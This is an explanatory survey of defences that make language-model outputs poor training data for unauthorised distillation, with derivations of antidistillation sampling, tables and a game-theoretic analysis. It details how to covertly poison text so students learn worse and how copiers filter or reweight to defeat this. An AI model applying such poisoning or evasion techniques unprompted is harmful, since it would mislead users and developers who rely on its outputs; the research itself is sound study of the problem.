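# Making language model outputs poor training data: methods, effects on distillation and costs to users

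## How one language model is trained on another's answers

Distillation means training one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. With language models, a developer usually sends the teacher a large set of questions, saves the answers, and trains the student to produce the same text. The student is often smaller and cheaper to run, and it can gain much of the teacher's skill for a fraction of what the teacher cost to build.

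Most distillation is ordinary engineering. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, gives two examples. Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, distilled its premium model into smaller downloadable ones, and OpenAI offers distillation tools to business customers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model into several smaller ones, which it then gave away.

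The dispute over distillation is about permission. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, classes distillation as authorised when a company does it in-house or under a permissive licence, and as adversarial when someone uses covert or indirect access, often in breach of the terms of use. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all reported adversarial campaigns. Because the same requests can also have innocent purposes, a provider cannot easily distinguish people copying its model from ordinary customers. One response is to change the text that both groups receive.

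### Tokens and probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. These probabilities are called the next-token distribution. The software draws one token at random from this distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

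A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, write the rule in a form equivalent to this one, where p is a token's original probability and τ the temperature:

new probability = p^(1/τ), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1

If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 1 leaves those probabilities unchanged. At 2 they become roughly 0.67 and 0.33, so the unlikely token turns up more often, and at 0.5 they become 0.94 and 0.06. At zero the software always picks the most likely token. Raising the temperature makes the text more varied and, past some point, worse.

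### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A student rarely starts from nothing. It is usually a model that has already absorbed a great deal of public text, and fine-tuning means training it further on a narrower collection, here the teacher's responses. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, give the quantity that this training minimises:

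loss = − Σ log P(next token of the teacher's response | the question and the response so far)

The loss is a sum over every token of every response. At each position, the student receives the question and the teacher's text up to that point, and assigns a probability to the token the teacher produced next. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, while a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.11. Training adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the total. A response of two thousand tokens therefore supplies two thousand small corrections, which is one reason long responses make good training material.

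Reinforcement learning needs no text for the model to copy. The model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, DeepSeek sampled sixteen attempts per question and compared each attempt's reward with the group's average. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

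But if all sixteen attempts fail in the same way, none is better than the average and there is nothing to reinforce. Fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions helps because, as CNAS points out, the student can then solve more of the problems it meets in reinforcement learning. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) lists many training programmes that run fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in sequence, sometimes several times. Distillation is then an early stage of training, and a student's score straight after it may not be the one that matters.

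### Why a reasoning trace teaches more than an answer

Many current models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, so a student model trained only on questions and answers has to infer the method. A trace shows the method, often including failed attempts.

Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, compare the difference to learning mathematics from a master's finished proofs alone or by also watching the master work. In their model, an unknown rule writes T symbols one after another, and the last symbol is the answer. They ask how many examples a learner needs to predict that answer reliably. When the examples show only the answer, the number can grow with T, and for some families of rules it grows in direct proportion. When the examples show all T symbols,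 the number does not depend on T, provided the family of rules has limited complexity (formally, finite VC dimension). The result assumes an idealised learner and yes-or-no answers, and for some families of rules answers alone do nearly as well. Still, it gives a reason to expect the advantage of traces to be largest where the reasoning is long.

Experiments mostly agree that training on reasoning traces helps the student. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) reports on two students, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned with and without traces for a task in which the model must sometimes decline to answer. Under the plainest prompt, the versions trained on traces did better on every measure. Answer quality was 11.6 points higher for Llama and 16.8 for Qwen, and the largest gap, about 19 points, was in whether the model's refusals were warranted. The runs with traces also had 3–6% more source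 examples, but that hardly explains gaps of this size.

*EKLAV* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results for students trained to rank tables by relevance to a question. Students that copied full traces beat students trained on answers alone on benchmarks close to the training data, but the answer-only students did better on three of four less familiar benchmarks. The best average on those four came from a third method, which showed students the teacher's trace during training but scored them only on the final answer. It beat full copying by 3.0 points and answer-only training by 5.5. Copying a trace word for word may therefore not be the best use of it, but withholding the trace still removes useful training material.

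### What a provider can change

A response from a commercial model has up to four parts, and the provider decides what happens to each.

Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, note that providers once offered token probabilities widely, but many have since restricted them because they help people extract a model's abilities. Providers now usually hide the reasoning trace too, and may instead give the user a shorter account of it, called a reasoning summary. The final answer is what the customer wants, and providers generally return it unaltered. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof, where leaving out steps would equally frustrate someone trying to copy the model and a researcher who needs the proof.

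Four techniques work within these limits:

- Antidistillation sampling changes the choice of each token as the teacher writes, favouring tokens that stay plausible but that would harm a student, as estimated on a proxy model (one the defender owns and uses in place of the unknown student).
- Trace rewriting alters a finished reasoning trace before the user sees it, so that it still reads sensibly but teaches less.
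- Summarisation keeps the trace on the provider's side and shows the user a reasoning summary.
- Watermarking puts a hidden statistical pattern into the text, which the provider can later test for in a suspected student.

Unlike the other three techniques, which aim to make the copy worse, the watermark does not weaken any model. Under Ma and colleagues' definition, a watermark succeeds only if a student trained on the marked text scores about as well as one trained on clean text. The provider gains a test that almost always detects training on the marked text and almost never flags a model that was not trained on it. The test can provide evidence of copying only after the copying has happened.

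### The first unteachable models

The name distillation comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, which built on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. Hinton and his colleagues trained a small network to match a large one's full set of probabilities, because even the probabilities given to wrong answers are informative. For example, an image classifier is unlikely to mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. On handwritten digits, this method cut a small network's test errors from 146 to 74, compared with 67 for the large network. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Undistillable*, tried to spoil that information. They trained an image classifier, which they called a "nasty teacher", to still rank the right class first while pushing its probabilities as far as possible from those of a normal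 network. Networks trained to imitate it performed worse. Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling the Undistillable*, then showed ways to learn from a nasty teacher anyway.

Little of this applies directly to commercial language models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that customers of these models do not receive the information the 2015 method requires, and that distillation today mostly means training on generated text. A defence therefore has to work through the text as well.

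### Measuring harm and cost

Judging any of these defences takes two measurements. Harm to the student is how much lower a student scores after training on altered outputs than after training on normal ones. Loss of quality for the user is how much worse the teacher's output becomes for paying users. A good defence causes a lot of harm to the student with very little loss of quality for the user.

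Harm in raw points is awkward to compare, since some students gain far more from a teacher than others. A more useful figure is the share of the student's gain that the defence removes:

share removed = (c − d) / (c − b)

Here b is the undistilled baseline, the student's score before any training on the teacher's outputs, c is its score after training on normal outputs, and d is its score after training on altered ones. In an invented example, b = 30, c = 60 and d = 45. Training on normal outputs raises the student's score by 30 points, and the defence removes 15 of those points, so the share is one half.

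The student's score of 45 means little without the baseline, b. If b had been 45, the same fall from 60 to 45 would have removed the whole gain, and the student's developer would have done as well without the teacher. If b had been 0, the student would have kept three quarters of the gain.

The share can also exceed 1, when altered outputs make a student perform worse than it would with no training at all. This happened in several cases in the nasty teacher experiments. The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, of three student networks on two standard collections of small images, and the share calculated from those accuracies.

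| Student and image set | b | c | d | Share removed | Teacher's accuracy, normal and nasty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 71.17 | 74.24 | 64.49 | 3.2 | 77.44 and 77.42 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 69.12 | 73.11 | 3.45 | 17.5 | 77.44 and 77.42 |
| ResNetC-20, CIFAR-10 | 92.28 | 92.49 | 88.01 | 21.3 | 95.13 and 94.56 |

ResNetC-20 has a larger share than MobileNetV2, even though ResNetC-20 lost about four points and MobileNetV2 collapsed. ResNetC-20 had gained only 0.21 points from the normal teacher, and dividing by such a small number inflates the share. The share means little unless c is well above b. Values far above 1 also matter less in practice than they might seem to, because a developer who tests the student can discard the bad text and go back to b.

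The teacher's score should be reported alongside the student's, because an easy way to produce bad training data is to make the teacher worse. Savani and colleagues compared antidistillation sampling with this approach. Raising the temperature eventually pushed a student below its undistilled baseline, but by then the teacher's accuracy had dropped to 20%. Antidistillation sampling did the same damage to the student while the teacher could still reach 70%.

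Users can also lose things that accuracy does not measure. If a provider replaces the reasoning trace with a summary, the final answer and therefore the teacher's score stay the same, but users can no longer check the working.

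## Theory: how antidistillation sampling is derived

Savani and colleagues presented antidistillation sampling at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. The derivation starts from the method's two aims, which are to keep the text probable under the teacher's ordinary next-token distribution and to make a student that trains on it worse at a task the provider wants to protect, such as solving mathematics problems.

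Keeping the text probable is easy because the teacher already computes a probability for every token. Most of the derivation concerns how the provider can estimate, for each possible next token, how much training on that token would harm a student.

### The effect of one training step

The provider cannot see the student, so it does the calculation on a proxy model with parameters θ. The provider also needs a measure of how badly the proxy does at the protected task, which Savani and colleagues call the downstream loss, ℓ(θ). For their experiments, they set aside 30% of the training questions from a benchmark such as GSM8K, a collection of school-level arithmetic word problems, and had the teacher write normal reasoning traces for them. The downstream loss is the proxy's fine-tuning loss on those traces, so a higher loss means the proxy is worse at predicting good solutions.

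Suppose the text so far is x, and the teacher might write token t next. One step of fine-tuning the proxy to make t more probable after x looks like this:

θ⁺ = θ + η ∇ log p(t | x; θ)

The symbol ∇ stands for a gradient, which is a list with one number per parameter. Each number gives the rate at which some quantity changes as that parameter rises, and here the quantity is the log probability the proxy assigns to t. The step size η is small and positive, so θ⁺ is the proxy after a little training on t. The harm done by t is the change in the downstream loss:

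Δ(t) = ℓ(θ⁺) − ℓ(θ)

If Δ(t) is positive, training on t makes the proxy worse at the task. If it is negative, t is a helpful token. The provider then adds Δ(t), multiplied by a strength setting λ, to the teacher's own score for the token:

new probability of t = exp( log p_teacher(t | x) / τ + λ Δ(t) ), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1

When λ is zero, this is ordinary temperature sampling. Savani and colleagues call Δ(t) a penalty, meaning a penalty on the student. The name is confusing because a high value makes the token more likely.

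### Why the direct calculation is too slow

This rule requires too much computation to use as it stands. To get Δ(t) for one candidate token, the provider has to compute a gradient, update the proxy, and measure the updated proxy's loss on all the held-out traces. It has to do this for every token in the vocabulary before the teacher can generate a single token.

Vocabularies usually contain more than 50,000 tokens. For a response of 1,000 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 would require 50 million gradients and 50 million runs through the held-out traces. The rest of the derivation removes these two requirements one at a time.

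### An inner product of two gradients

The runs through the held-out traces disappear once the training step becomes very small. Divide Δ(t) by η and let η shrink towards zero. The result is the rate at which the downstream loss changes as training on t begins:

Δ(t) / η → ⟨ ∇ℓ(θ), ∇ log p(t | x; θ) ⟩

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. For example, in a proxy with only two parameters and ∇ℓ = (2, −1), raising the first parameter increases the loss, and raising the second reduces it at half the rate. If training on t moves the parameters in the direction (1, 1), the loss rises at a rate of 2 × 1 + (−1) × 1 = 1, so t is a harmful token.

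Dividing by η makes no important difference because it scales every candidate's number by the same factor, and λ can absorb that factor, as Savani and colleagues note in their slides.

∇ℓ depends on neither the candidate token nor the text so far, so the provider can compute it once, before serving any customer, and store it as g. The other gradient, ∇ log p(t | x; θ), still differs for every candidate, so generating each token would still require computing 50,000 gradients.

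### Swapping the two gradients

An inner product is symmetric, so the rate at which the loss changes when the proxy trains on t equals the rate at which the log probability of t changes when the proxy's parameters move in the direction g. The provider can therefore move the parameters towards a higher loss and see which tokens become more probable.

This is much cheaper, because one push serves for the whole vocabulary. A single forward pass, meaning one ordinary run of the model on the text so far, produces the probabilities of all the tokens together. The provider makes two copies of the proxy, shifts one a small distance ε along g and the other the same distance the opposite way, and compares them:

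Δ̂(t) = [ log p(t | x; θ + εg) − log p(t | x; θ − εg) ] / 2ε

Since g points towards higher loss, the proxy with parameters θ + εg is slightly worse at the protected task, and the one with θ − εg is slightly better. A token has a high penalty term when the worse proxy gives it more probability than the better one does. Sampling favours these tokens, so the student trains on text that a slightly worse model would be more likely to write.

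Here is an invented case with three tokens, in which the unshifted proxy gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and ε is 0.01:

| Token | Worse copy | Better copy | Penalty term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4900 | 0.5100 | −2 |
| B | 0.2525 | 0.2475 | 1 |
| C | 0.2576 | 0.2426 | 3 |

For token C, the difference between the two log probabilities is 0.06, and dividing by 2ε, or 0.02, gives 3.

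The average of these penalty terms, weighted by the proxy's own probabilities, is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 0. The average is always zero for the exact inner product, because a model can make some tokens more probable only by making others less probable. To a first approximation, then, a model learns nothing from its own unfiltered text, but it does learn from a teacher whose probabilities differ from its own in a useful direction. If the teacher gives these tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the average is −0.6, and training on the teacher's normal text lowers the proxy's loss.

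### How far to shift the copies

The comparison gives the exact inner product only in the limit as ε goes to zero, but a computer cannot make ε arbitrarily small. The models in these experiments store numbers in bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits, so a very small shift is lost to rounding. If the shift is too large, the proxy's response is no longer close to linear.

Savani and colleagues looked for a value in between by comparing the list of penalty terms with an exact calculation. They settled on ε = 0.01 for their proxy, but warn that the best value may depend heavily on the model. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026) adapted the method to image classifiers in *ADS-C* and chose ε in a similar way, arriving at 0.003 for two image datasets and 0.01 for a third. When Ma and colleagues reproduced the original method, they got their best results with 0.001.

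The exact calculation is also possible during sampling, using a Jacobian-vector product. But common software for running language models does not fully support this technique, and Savani and colleagues found that it made sampling about eight times slower and gave similar results. The approximation therefore seems to cause little error, at least once ε is tuned.

### The complete procedure

Before deployment, the provider computes g on the held-out traces and saves the two shifted copies of the proxy. After that, it does the following for every token:

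1. Run the teacher on the text so far to get its next-token distribution.
2. Run both copies of the proxy on the same text.
3. Compute Δ̂(t) for every token from the difference between the two copies.
4. Draw the next token with probability proportional to exp( log p_teacher(t | x) / τ + λ Δ̂(t) ), add it to the text, and repeat.

The rule has three settings. ε affects only how accurate the penalty terms are. λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the teacher's own probabilities. Zero gives normal sampling, and Xu and colleagues' slides on a later method describe the poisoning as at its maximum when λ is very large. The temperature τ divides the teacher's part of the score but not the penalty, so lowering it makes it harder for the penalty to displace the teacher's most probable token. Savani and colleagues used τ = 0.6 and report that values between 0 and 1 made little difference to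 how well the method worked.

Values of λ from different experiments are not comparable, because the effect of λ depends on the scale of the downstream loss. Doubling the loss doubles every penalty term, so half the λ then has the same effect. The scale can differ, for instance, because one experiment sums errors and another averages them. Savani and colleagues report that the teacher scored 70.8% on GSM8K at a λ of about 0.0036. Libon and colleagues, using the same teacher and proxy, report 70% at a λ of 0.107.

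### A worked example

The three tokens from before, A, B and C, have teacher probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and penalty terms of −2, 1 and 3, and the temperature is 1. A, the most likely token, is the only one that would help a student, and C, the least likely, would do the most harm.

With λ = 0.2, token A's score is 0.6 × e^(−0.4), or about 0.402. B's is 0.3 × e^(0.2), or about 0.366, and C's is 0.1 × e^(0.6), or about 0.182. Dividing each score by their sum, 0.951, gives the new probabilities.

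| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Probability of B | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Probability of C | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Average penalty term | −0.60 | 0.11 | 1.20 |
| Distance from the teacher (KL) | 0 | 0.07 | 0.45 |

The average penalty term is the expected harm to the proxy from the sampled token. At λ = 0.2 it is just above zero, so the text no longer helps the proxy, and A is still the most likely token. At λ = 0.5 the text clearly harms the proxy, but the teacher samples A, its most likely token without the penalty, less than one time in five.

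The last row measures the effect on the user with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new distribution is from the old one. It is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over tokens drawn from the new distribution. Raising λ from 0.2 to 0.5 multiplies the divergence by about six, while the change in the average penalty from its starting value of −0.6 grows only two and a half times. In this example, a little harm to distillation changes the user's output only slightly, but each further increase in harm changes it more.

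Savani and colleagues simply propose adding the penalty to the log probabilities. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, give a reason for this form. They model a provider that tries to make its outputs as useless as possible to a given student while keeping the KL divergence from the original teacher under a fixed limit. The solution has the same exponential form, and the limit determines λ. So at a temperature of 1, the distribution for λ = 0.2 has the highest average penalty of any distribution at least as close to the teacher.

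Closeness in this sense is only a proxy for quality. A token with a probability of 0.1 might be a harmless synonym or a wrong digit, and the KL divergence does not distinguish the two. Allouah and colleagues' result applies to whole responses, but any practical version must choose token by token, which only approximates it. The teacher also continues from each chosen token, so an odd one can damage the text that follows, and the penalty term does not include that damage. Libon and colleagues describe how, once the altered text starts repeating itself, each repetition makes the next more likely, and the loop often continues until the response reaches its length limit.

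### Where the penalty takes effect

The teacher in the example spreads its probability across the three tokens. If it instead gave A a probability of 0.98, B 0.015 and C 0.005, the same penalty terms would lower A only to 0.96 with λ = 0.2 and to 0.88 with λ = 0.5.

For each rival token there is a value of λ at which it overtakes the favourite, which Ullah and Khojasteh call the flip threshold. At a temperature of 1 it is

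λ = log(p_favourite / p_rival) / (penalty of rival − penalty of favourite)

In the original example, B overtakes A at log(2) / 3, or about 0.23, and for the confident teacher it does so at log(0.98 / 0.015) / 3, or about 1.4. As this predicts, Libon and colleagues found that in real text the method changes the most likely token more often where the teacher is uncertain. A proof step with only one sensible continuation will mostly stay the same, while openings and transitions between paragraphs are more likely to change.

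Image classifiers are an extreme case because they often give their top answer a probability above 99%. When Ullah and Khojasteh applied the method to them unchanged, it did almost nothing below a λ of about 0.2. At a λ of 0.5 on CIFAR-100, it lowered the teacher's accuracy by 12.2 points and the student's by only 5.9. They fixed this by capping λ separately for each image, just below the point where the top answer would change, so that the teacher's accuracy cannot fall. The classifier's customers receive the full list of probabilities, and the harm is in the probabilities of the other answers.

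That remedy does not work for text, because a reader sees only the sampled tokens. If a language model always wrote its most likely token, a cap that protected that token would leave the text unchanged for both the user and the student. Antidistillation sampling can work on text only if it sometimes changes what the teacher writes.

### Computing cost

Each token now takes one forward pass through the teacher and two through the proxy, whatever the value of λ. Savani and colleagues used a teacher with 7 billion parameters and a proxy with 3 billion, and estimate that the method roughly doubles the computation. A smaller proxy would reduce the overhead but might resemble the student less.

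Measured times are longer than that estimate. With models of the same sizes, Allouah and colleagues found that generating text took 2.93 times as long as normal on GSM8K and 3.85 times as long on MATH, a set of competition problems. That would be expensive for a company that serves millions of customers, in addition to any loss of quality. Zico Kolter, who developed the method with Savani and colleagues, mentioned the two extra passes in an April 2025 talk when explaining why the method was not yet ready for practical use.

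Allouah and colleagues also derive a cheaper rule by swapping the gradient-based penalty for a simpler guess at what a student would learn from: the tokens to which the teacher gives much more probability than the proxy does. Playing these down leads to a blend of the two models,

new probability of t ∝ p_teacher(t | x)^(1−γ) × p_proxy(t | x)^γ

where γ sets the strength. This needs one proxy pass per token and no held-out traces, and it took 1.64 times the normal generation time on GSM8K and 2.33 times on MATH.

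The blend is less selective. In the three-token example, the teacher gives both A and B 1.2 times the probability that the proxy gives them. The blend therefore lowers their probabilities by the same proportion, even though training on A would help the proxy and training on B would harm it.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation is valid for one small training step of the proxy model on the chosen task. Applying it to a real student requires four assumptions, and the student's developer controls most of what those assumptions depend on.

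The derivation assumes that the student takes one small gradient step. When steps are tiny, the effects of individual tokens add up, so the sum of the penalty terms predicts the total change in the loss. Real fine-tuning takes many more steps, about 650 in the GSM8K experiments, which made four passes over 5,231 training questions in batches of 32. These updates move the student far from its starting point, but g gives the slope of the loss only at the proxy's starting point. Even so, Savani and colleagues report that their students' loss on the held-out questions rose during training, so the prediction can hold over many steps. A developer can also continue with another kind of training, and Javaheri and colleagues show that reinforcement learning can undo much of the harm.

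The derivation assumes that the proxy resembles the student, because every gradient in it is the proxy's. For the real student, the inner product could be smaller or have the opposite sign. If the sign were opposite, the provider would be promoting tokens that help the student. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) writes out the inner product for a related watermarking method. It depends on the probabilities the model currently gives to each token and on how far a change to the model's parameters moves the scores of different tokens together, both of which vary between models.

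*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) notes that antidistillation sampling and a related defence both rely on a proxy in this way, and proposes altering the style of the text instead, which needs no proxy. The experiments by Savani and colleagues give the assumption some support, since the proxy was a Qwen model and the student a Llama model of similar size. They are weaker evidence that it holds for a student many times larger, or one that has already had extensive training in mathematics. A developer who chooses such a model for ordinary reasons may violate the assumption without trying to defeat the defence.

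The derivation assumes that the provider knows which task to protect, because the penalty targets whatever the held-out traces measure. If they contain school arithmetic, the derivation gives no reason to expect harm to a student being trained to write software. A provider could include many tasks in the downstream loss, but g would then be an average of their gradients. A token with a penalty term of 2 for mathematics and −2 for programming would average zero, so the method would neither favor nor penalize it.

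The stored gradient is also the same for every request, as Xu and colleagues point out. A customer who asks for a poem therefore gets text that the provider has altered to make it worse training data for mathematics, unless the provider uses the method only for certain requests.

The derivation assumes that the student trains on every token the teacher writes. A developer can make this assumption false, without knowing anything about λ or the proxy, by deleting suspicious passages, discarding whole responses or asking the same question again. Kolter conceded in the same talk that filters could probably get round the method. Hartman and Choraria (2026) explain in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that filtering is feasible because existing defences often leave broken syntax and chains of repetition, which make altered traces statistically distinguishable from normal ones.

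Allouah and colleagues also derive how a student's developer should weight traces it has already received. The developer computes the same inner product for a whole trace, using the student's own parameters, and reverses the sign to get the trace's value for learning. The trace's training weight is proportional to exp(κ × value), where κ sets how selective the weighting is, so helpful traces count for more and harmful ones for almost nothing. The developer can calculate this value more accurately than the provider can, because the developer knows which model is learning and which task matters, while the provider has to guess both.

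## Theory: can text help readers and still fail to teach a model?

A better method than antidistillation sampling might avoid some of these weaknesses. A broader argument applies to any defence that works by changing the text. Javaheri and colleagues make it when they discuss which defences could work, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. A useful answer contains information about how to solve the problem.
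2. The student's developer can process the text in any way before training on it.
3. So whatever helps a reader can also help a student.

Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof, where missing steps hurt both a researcher reading it and a rival training a model on it. They conclude that defences applied to single responses probably cannot prevent distillation unless the provider is willing to disappoint users as well as rivals. For instance, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuses cybersecurity requests, which reportedly foiled a rival's attempt to copy those skills.

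### Does a useful answer reveal the method?

The first premise holds for a proof, because the proof is the method. It is weaker for a calculation, because a user who wants only the number loses nothing when the reasoning is removed. *DistillGuard* (2026) evaluates several defences, including one that removes the reasoning in this way, so that a mathematics question might return only "42".

Allouah and colleagues measured how much a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, learns from answers without reasoning. On the school arithmetic of GSM8K, training on questions and answers raised its score only from 0.8% to 3.4%, while training on reasoning from three commercial models raised it to between 52% and 55%. On the harder MATH problems, answers alone raised it from 1.0% to 11.3%, and the commercial models' reasoning raised it only to between 12% and 16%. Starting scores this close to zero suggest that the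 small model was partly learning how to present an answer. Even so, withholding the reasoning protected far less on MATH than on GSM8K.

### What can processing restore?

The second premise is true as far as it goes, since nobody can stop a developer from deleting, rephrasing or expanding text. Processing cannot recover information the provider has removed, but the developer can add information from elsewhere. In Javaheri and colleagues' own attack, a weak model expands reasoning summaries into full-length traces. These traces only have to teach the student to solve somewhat harder problems than before, even if they differ from the hidden ones. Reinforcement learning then makes the student more reliable at those problems.

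This works because a problem is easier to solve with hints than without them. It should work less well where the hints give too little information for any of the developer's models to solve the problem. The conclusion does not establish how much a student model gains or what the processing costs.

### Raising the cost

A defence may be worth having even if it only makes copying slower or more expensive. Javaheri and colleagues accept that summaries force a developer to do extra work, but consider that work cheap compared with reinforcement learning.

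*Antidistillation is Cheap* proposes giving altered answers only to accounts that a detector has flagged, without telling the account holders. A banned customer can open a new account, but one who does not know about the defence keeps paying for bad data until the student model performs worse than expected. The plan depends on an accurate detector, which the paper assumes and does not build.

Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, offer an economic model of the rival's decision. The rival buys n tokens from the established company as training data, and the quality of its own model is

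quality = q_max − k / n^t

Here q_max is a ceiling below the quality of the original model, k is larger when training is less efficient, and t, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly quality improves with more data. Sen and colleagues do not model altered text, but a defence that makes each token less useful for training would raise k. If k doubles, the rival needs 2^(1/t) times as many tokens to reach the same quality, or four times as many when t is 0.5. q_max would not change, so a rival with enough money could still approach it.

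Higher costs do not always reduce copying. In the model, when the established company's price is low, raising it makes the rival distil more. The rival cannot win on price against a cheap product, so it has to compete on quality. Above a certain price, further increases make the rival distil less. But the price is both what the rival pays for data and what it must undercut, so the finding does not apply directly to a defence that raises only the cost of data.

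Sen and colleagues also show that a large enough fine stops distillation completely if regulators can detect it reliably. Watermarks would therefore be useful for detection even if all text that helps readers can also teach a model. However, users could be worse off, because a company without a rival can charge monopoly prices.

### Form and content

Fine-tuning copies a teacher's wording as well as its ideas, and the wording may affect how much the student improves. *Antidistillation is Cheap* builds on a finding by Lippmann and Yang (2025) that distilled models owe much of their improvement to imitating the teacher's style. In their experiment, training on synthetic responses with a uniform style helped a model more than training on a stronger model's complex reasoning. A provider might therefore keep the content but worsen the style, for example by adding digressions or dense jargon. Hartman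 and Choraria similarly delete sentences in which the teacher plans or checks its work.

But form is also the easiest part of a text to replace. If a uniform style helps training, a developer can ask any competent model to rewrite the teacher's answers in that style. Spoiling the form should therefore work best against developers who train on the text without rewriting it.

### Readers who need less than a student

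Some readers use only part of the output that a student model would learn from. Customers of an image classifier usually want the top label, which Ullah and Khojasteh's method preserves while it alters the other probabilities. The method harms customers who need all the probabilities, for instance to estimate risk. A developer who trains a student on the labels alone avoids the altered probabilities, but gets only the information that any labelling service provides.

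Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, express this idea in terms of information theory. They call the text so far X, the correct next token Y, and the teacher's scores for all possible tokens Z. Their measure of what a student can extract is the conditional mutual information:

I(X; Z | Y) = H(X | Y) − H(X | Z, Y)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The formula measures how much someone who already knows the correct token can learn about the preceding text from the scores. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying the scores by a fixed matrix cannot increase this amount, and they train a matrix that reduces it while keeping the correct token likely.

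If the scores contain no information beyond the correct token, the measure is zero. The student can still learn, because distillation becomes ordinary fine-tuning on the correct tokens, as Fang and colleagues note. The theory therefore applies only to students trained on token probabilities, and it offers no protection against the more usual student trained on text alone.

Readers who need less from a text than a model does are mainly those who skip the reasoning. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) uses the term "anti-distillation hacking" for keeping the final answer correct while degrading the steps that lead to it. Degraded steps don't affect a reader who skips them, but the provider could serve that reader equally well by hiding the steps.

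### The Distillation Game

Allouah and colleagues' *The Distillation Game* formalises a limited version of the second premise, in which the developer can choose which responses to emphasise but cannot rewrite them. The provider first picks a released model r, which must stay close to the normal teacher p. The developer then decides how much weight to give each released response, which amounts to choosing a training distribution s that must stay close to r.

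Both players care about v(x, y), the value to the student of training on response y to prompt x. The developer wants the average value to be high and the provider wants it to be low:

min over r, max over s, of the average of v(x, y) when y is drawn from s,
with KL(r‖p) ≤ δ and KL(s‖r) ≤ ρ

KL is the divergence used earlier to measure the effect on users. δ is the furthest the provider will let the text drift from normal, and ρ measures how selective the developer can be. A developer with ρ = 0 is passive and trains on all responses equally.

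The main theorem yields the two exponential rules described earlier, each of which is a player's best response when the other's behaviour is fixed:

developer: s(y | x) ∝ r(y | x) exp(κ v(x, y))
provider: r(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) exp(−λ v(x, y))

The provider makes valuable responses rarer, and the developer gives extra weight to the ones that remain. Substituting the second rule into the first gives s ∝ p exp((κ − λ) v). If κ equals λ, the exponential factor is 1 and the developer recovers the normal teacher's distribution. In this idealised setting, reweighting can fully undo a defence that makes valuable responses rare without eliminating them. In practice the recovery is partial, because the developer has a finite number of responses and only an estimate of v.

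The provider's rule is also not its best strategy against a developer who will reweight. Allouah and colleagues prove that the full game has an optimal pair of strategies. Where the developer's best κ is finite, the provider should minimise the average over prompts of

log Σ r(y | x) exp(κ v(x, y))

The exponential gives the most valuable responses a disproportionate influence on this sum. Suppose one defence produces responses worth −1 90% of the time and 3 the other 10%, while another produces only responses worth 0. The averages are −0.6 and 0, so the first defence looks stronger. But a developer who reweights with κ = 0.5 raises the first average to 0.8 and cannot change the second. A provider facing such a developer should therefore worry about even a small share of valuable responses.

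Two assumptions limit the theorem. The first is that the developer can estimate v, which requires trusted solutions to the kind of problem the student should learn. Public benchmarks supply these for school mathematics, but such solutions may be scarce for a skill that only the teacher has. The second is that text is useful to readers to the extent that it is close to the normal teacher's output. The theorem therefore does not rule out text that differs greatly from that output but is just as useful to readers.

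### Experiments with a student that adapts

Allouah and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling and their own defence, Product-of-Experts, which is the blend of teacher and proxy described earlier. The teacher had 7 billion parameters and the student was again Llama-3.2-3B. For each defence, they trained a passive and an adaptive student on the same traces with the same settings, except that the adaptive student gave more weight to traces with a higher estimated value. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

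| Benchmark and sampling method | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, normal | 87 | 57 | 57 |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 82 | 39 | 49 |
| MATH, normal | 62 | 15 | 15 |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60 | 9 | 13 |

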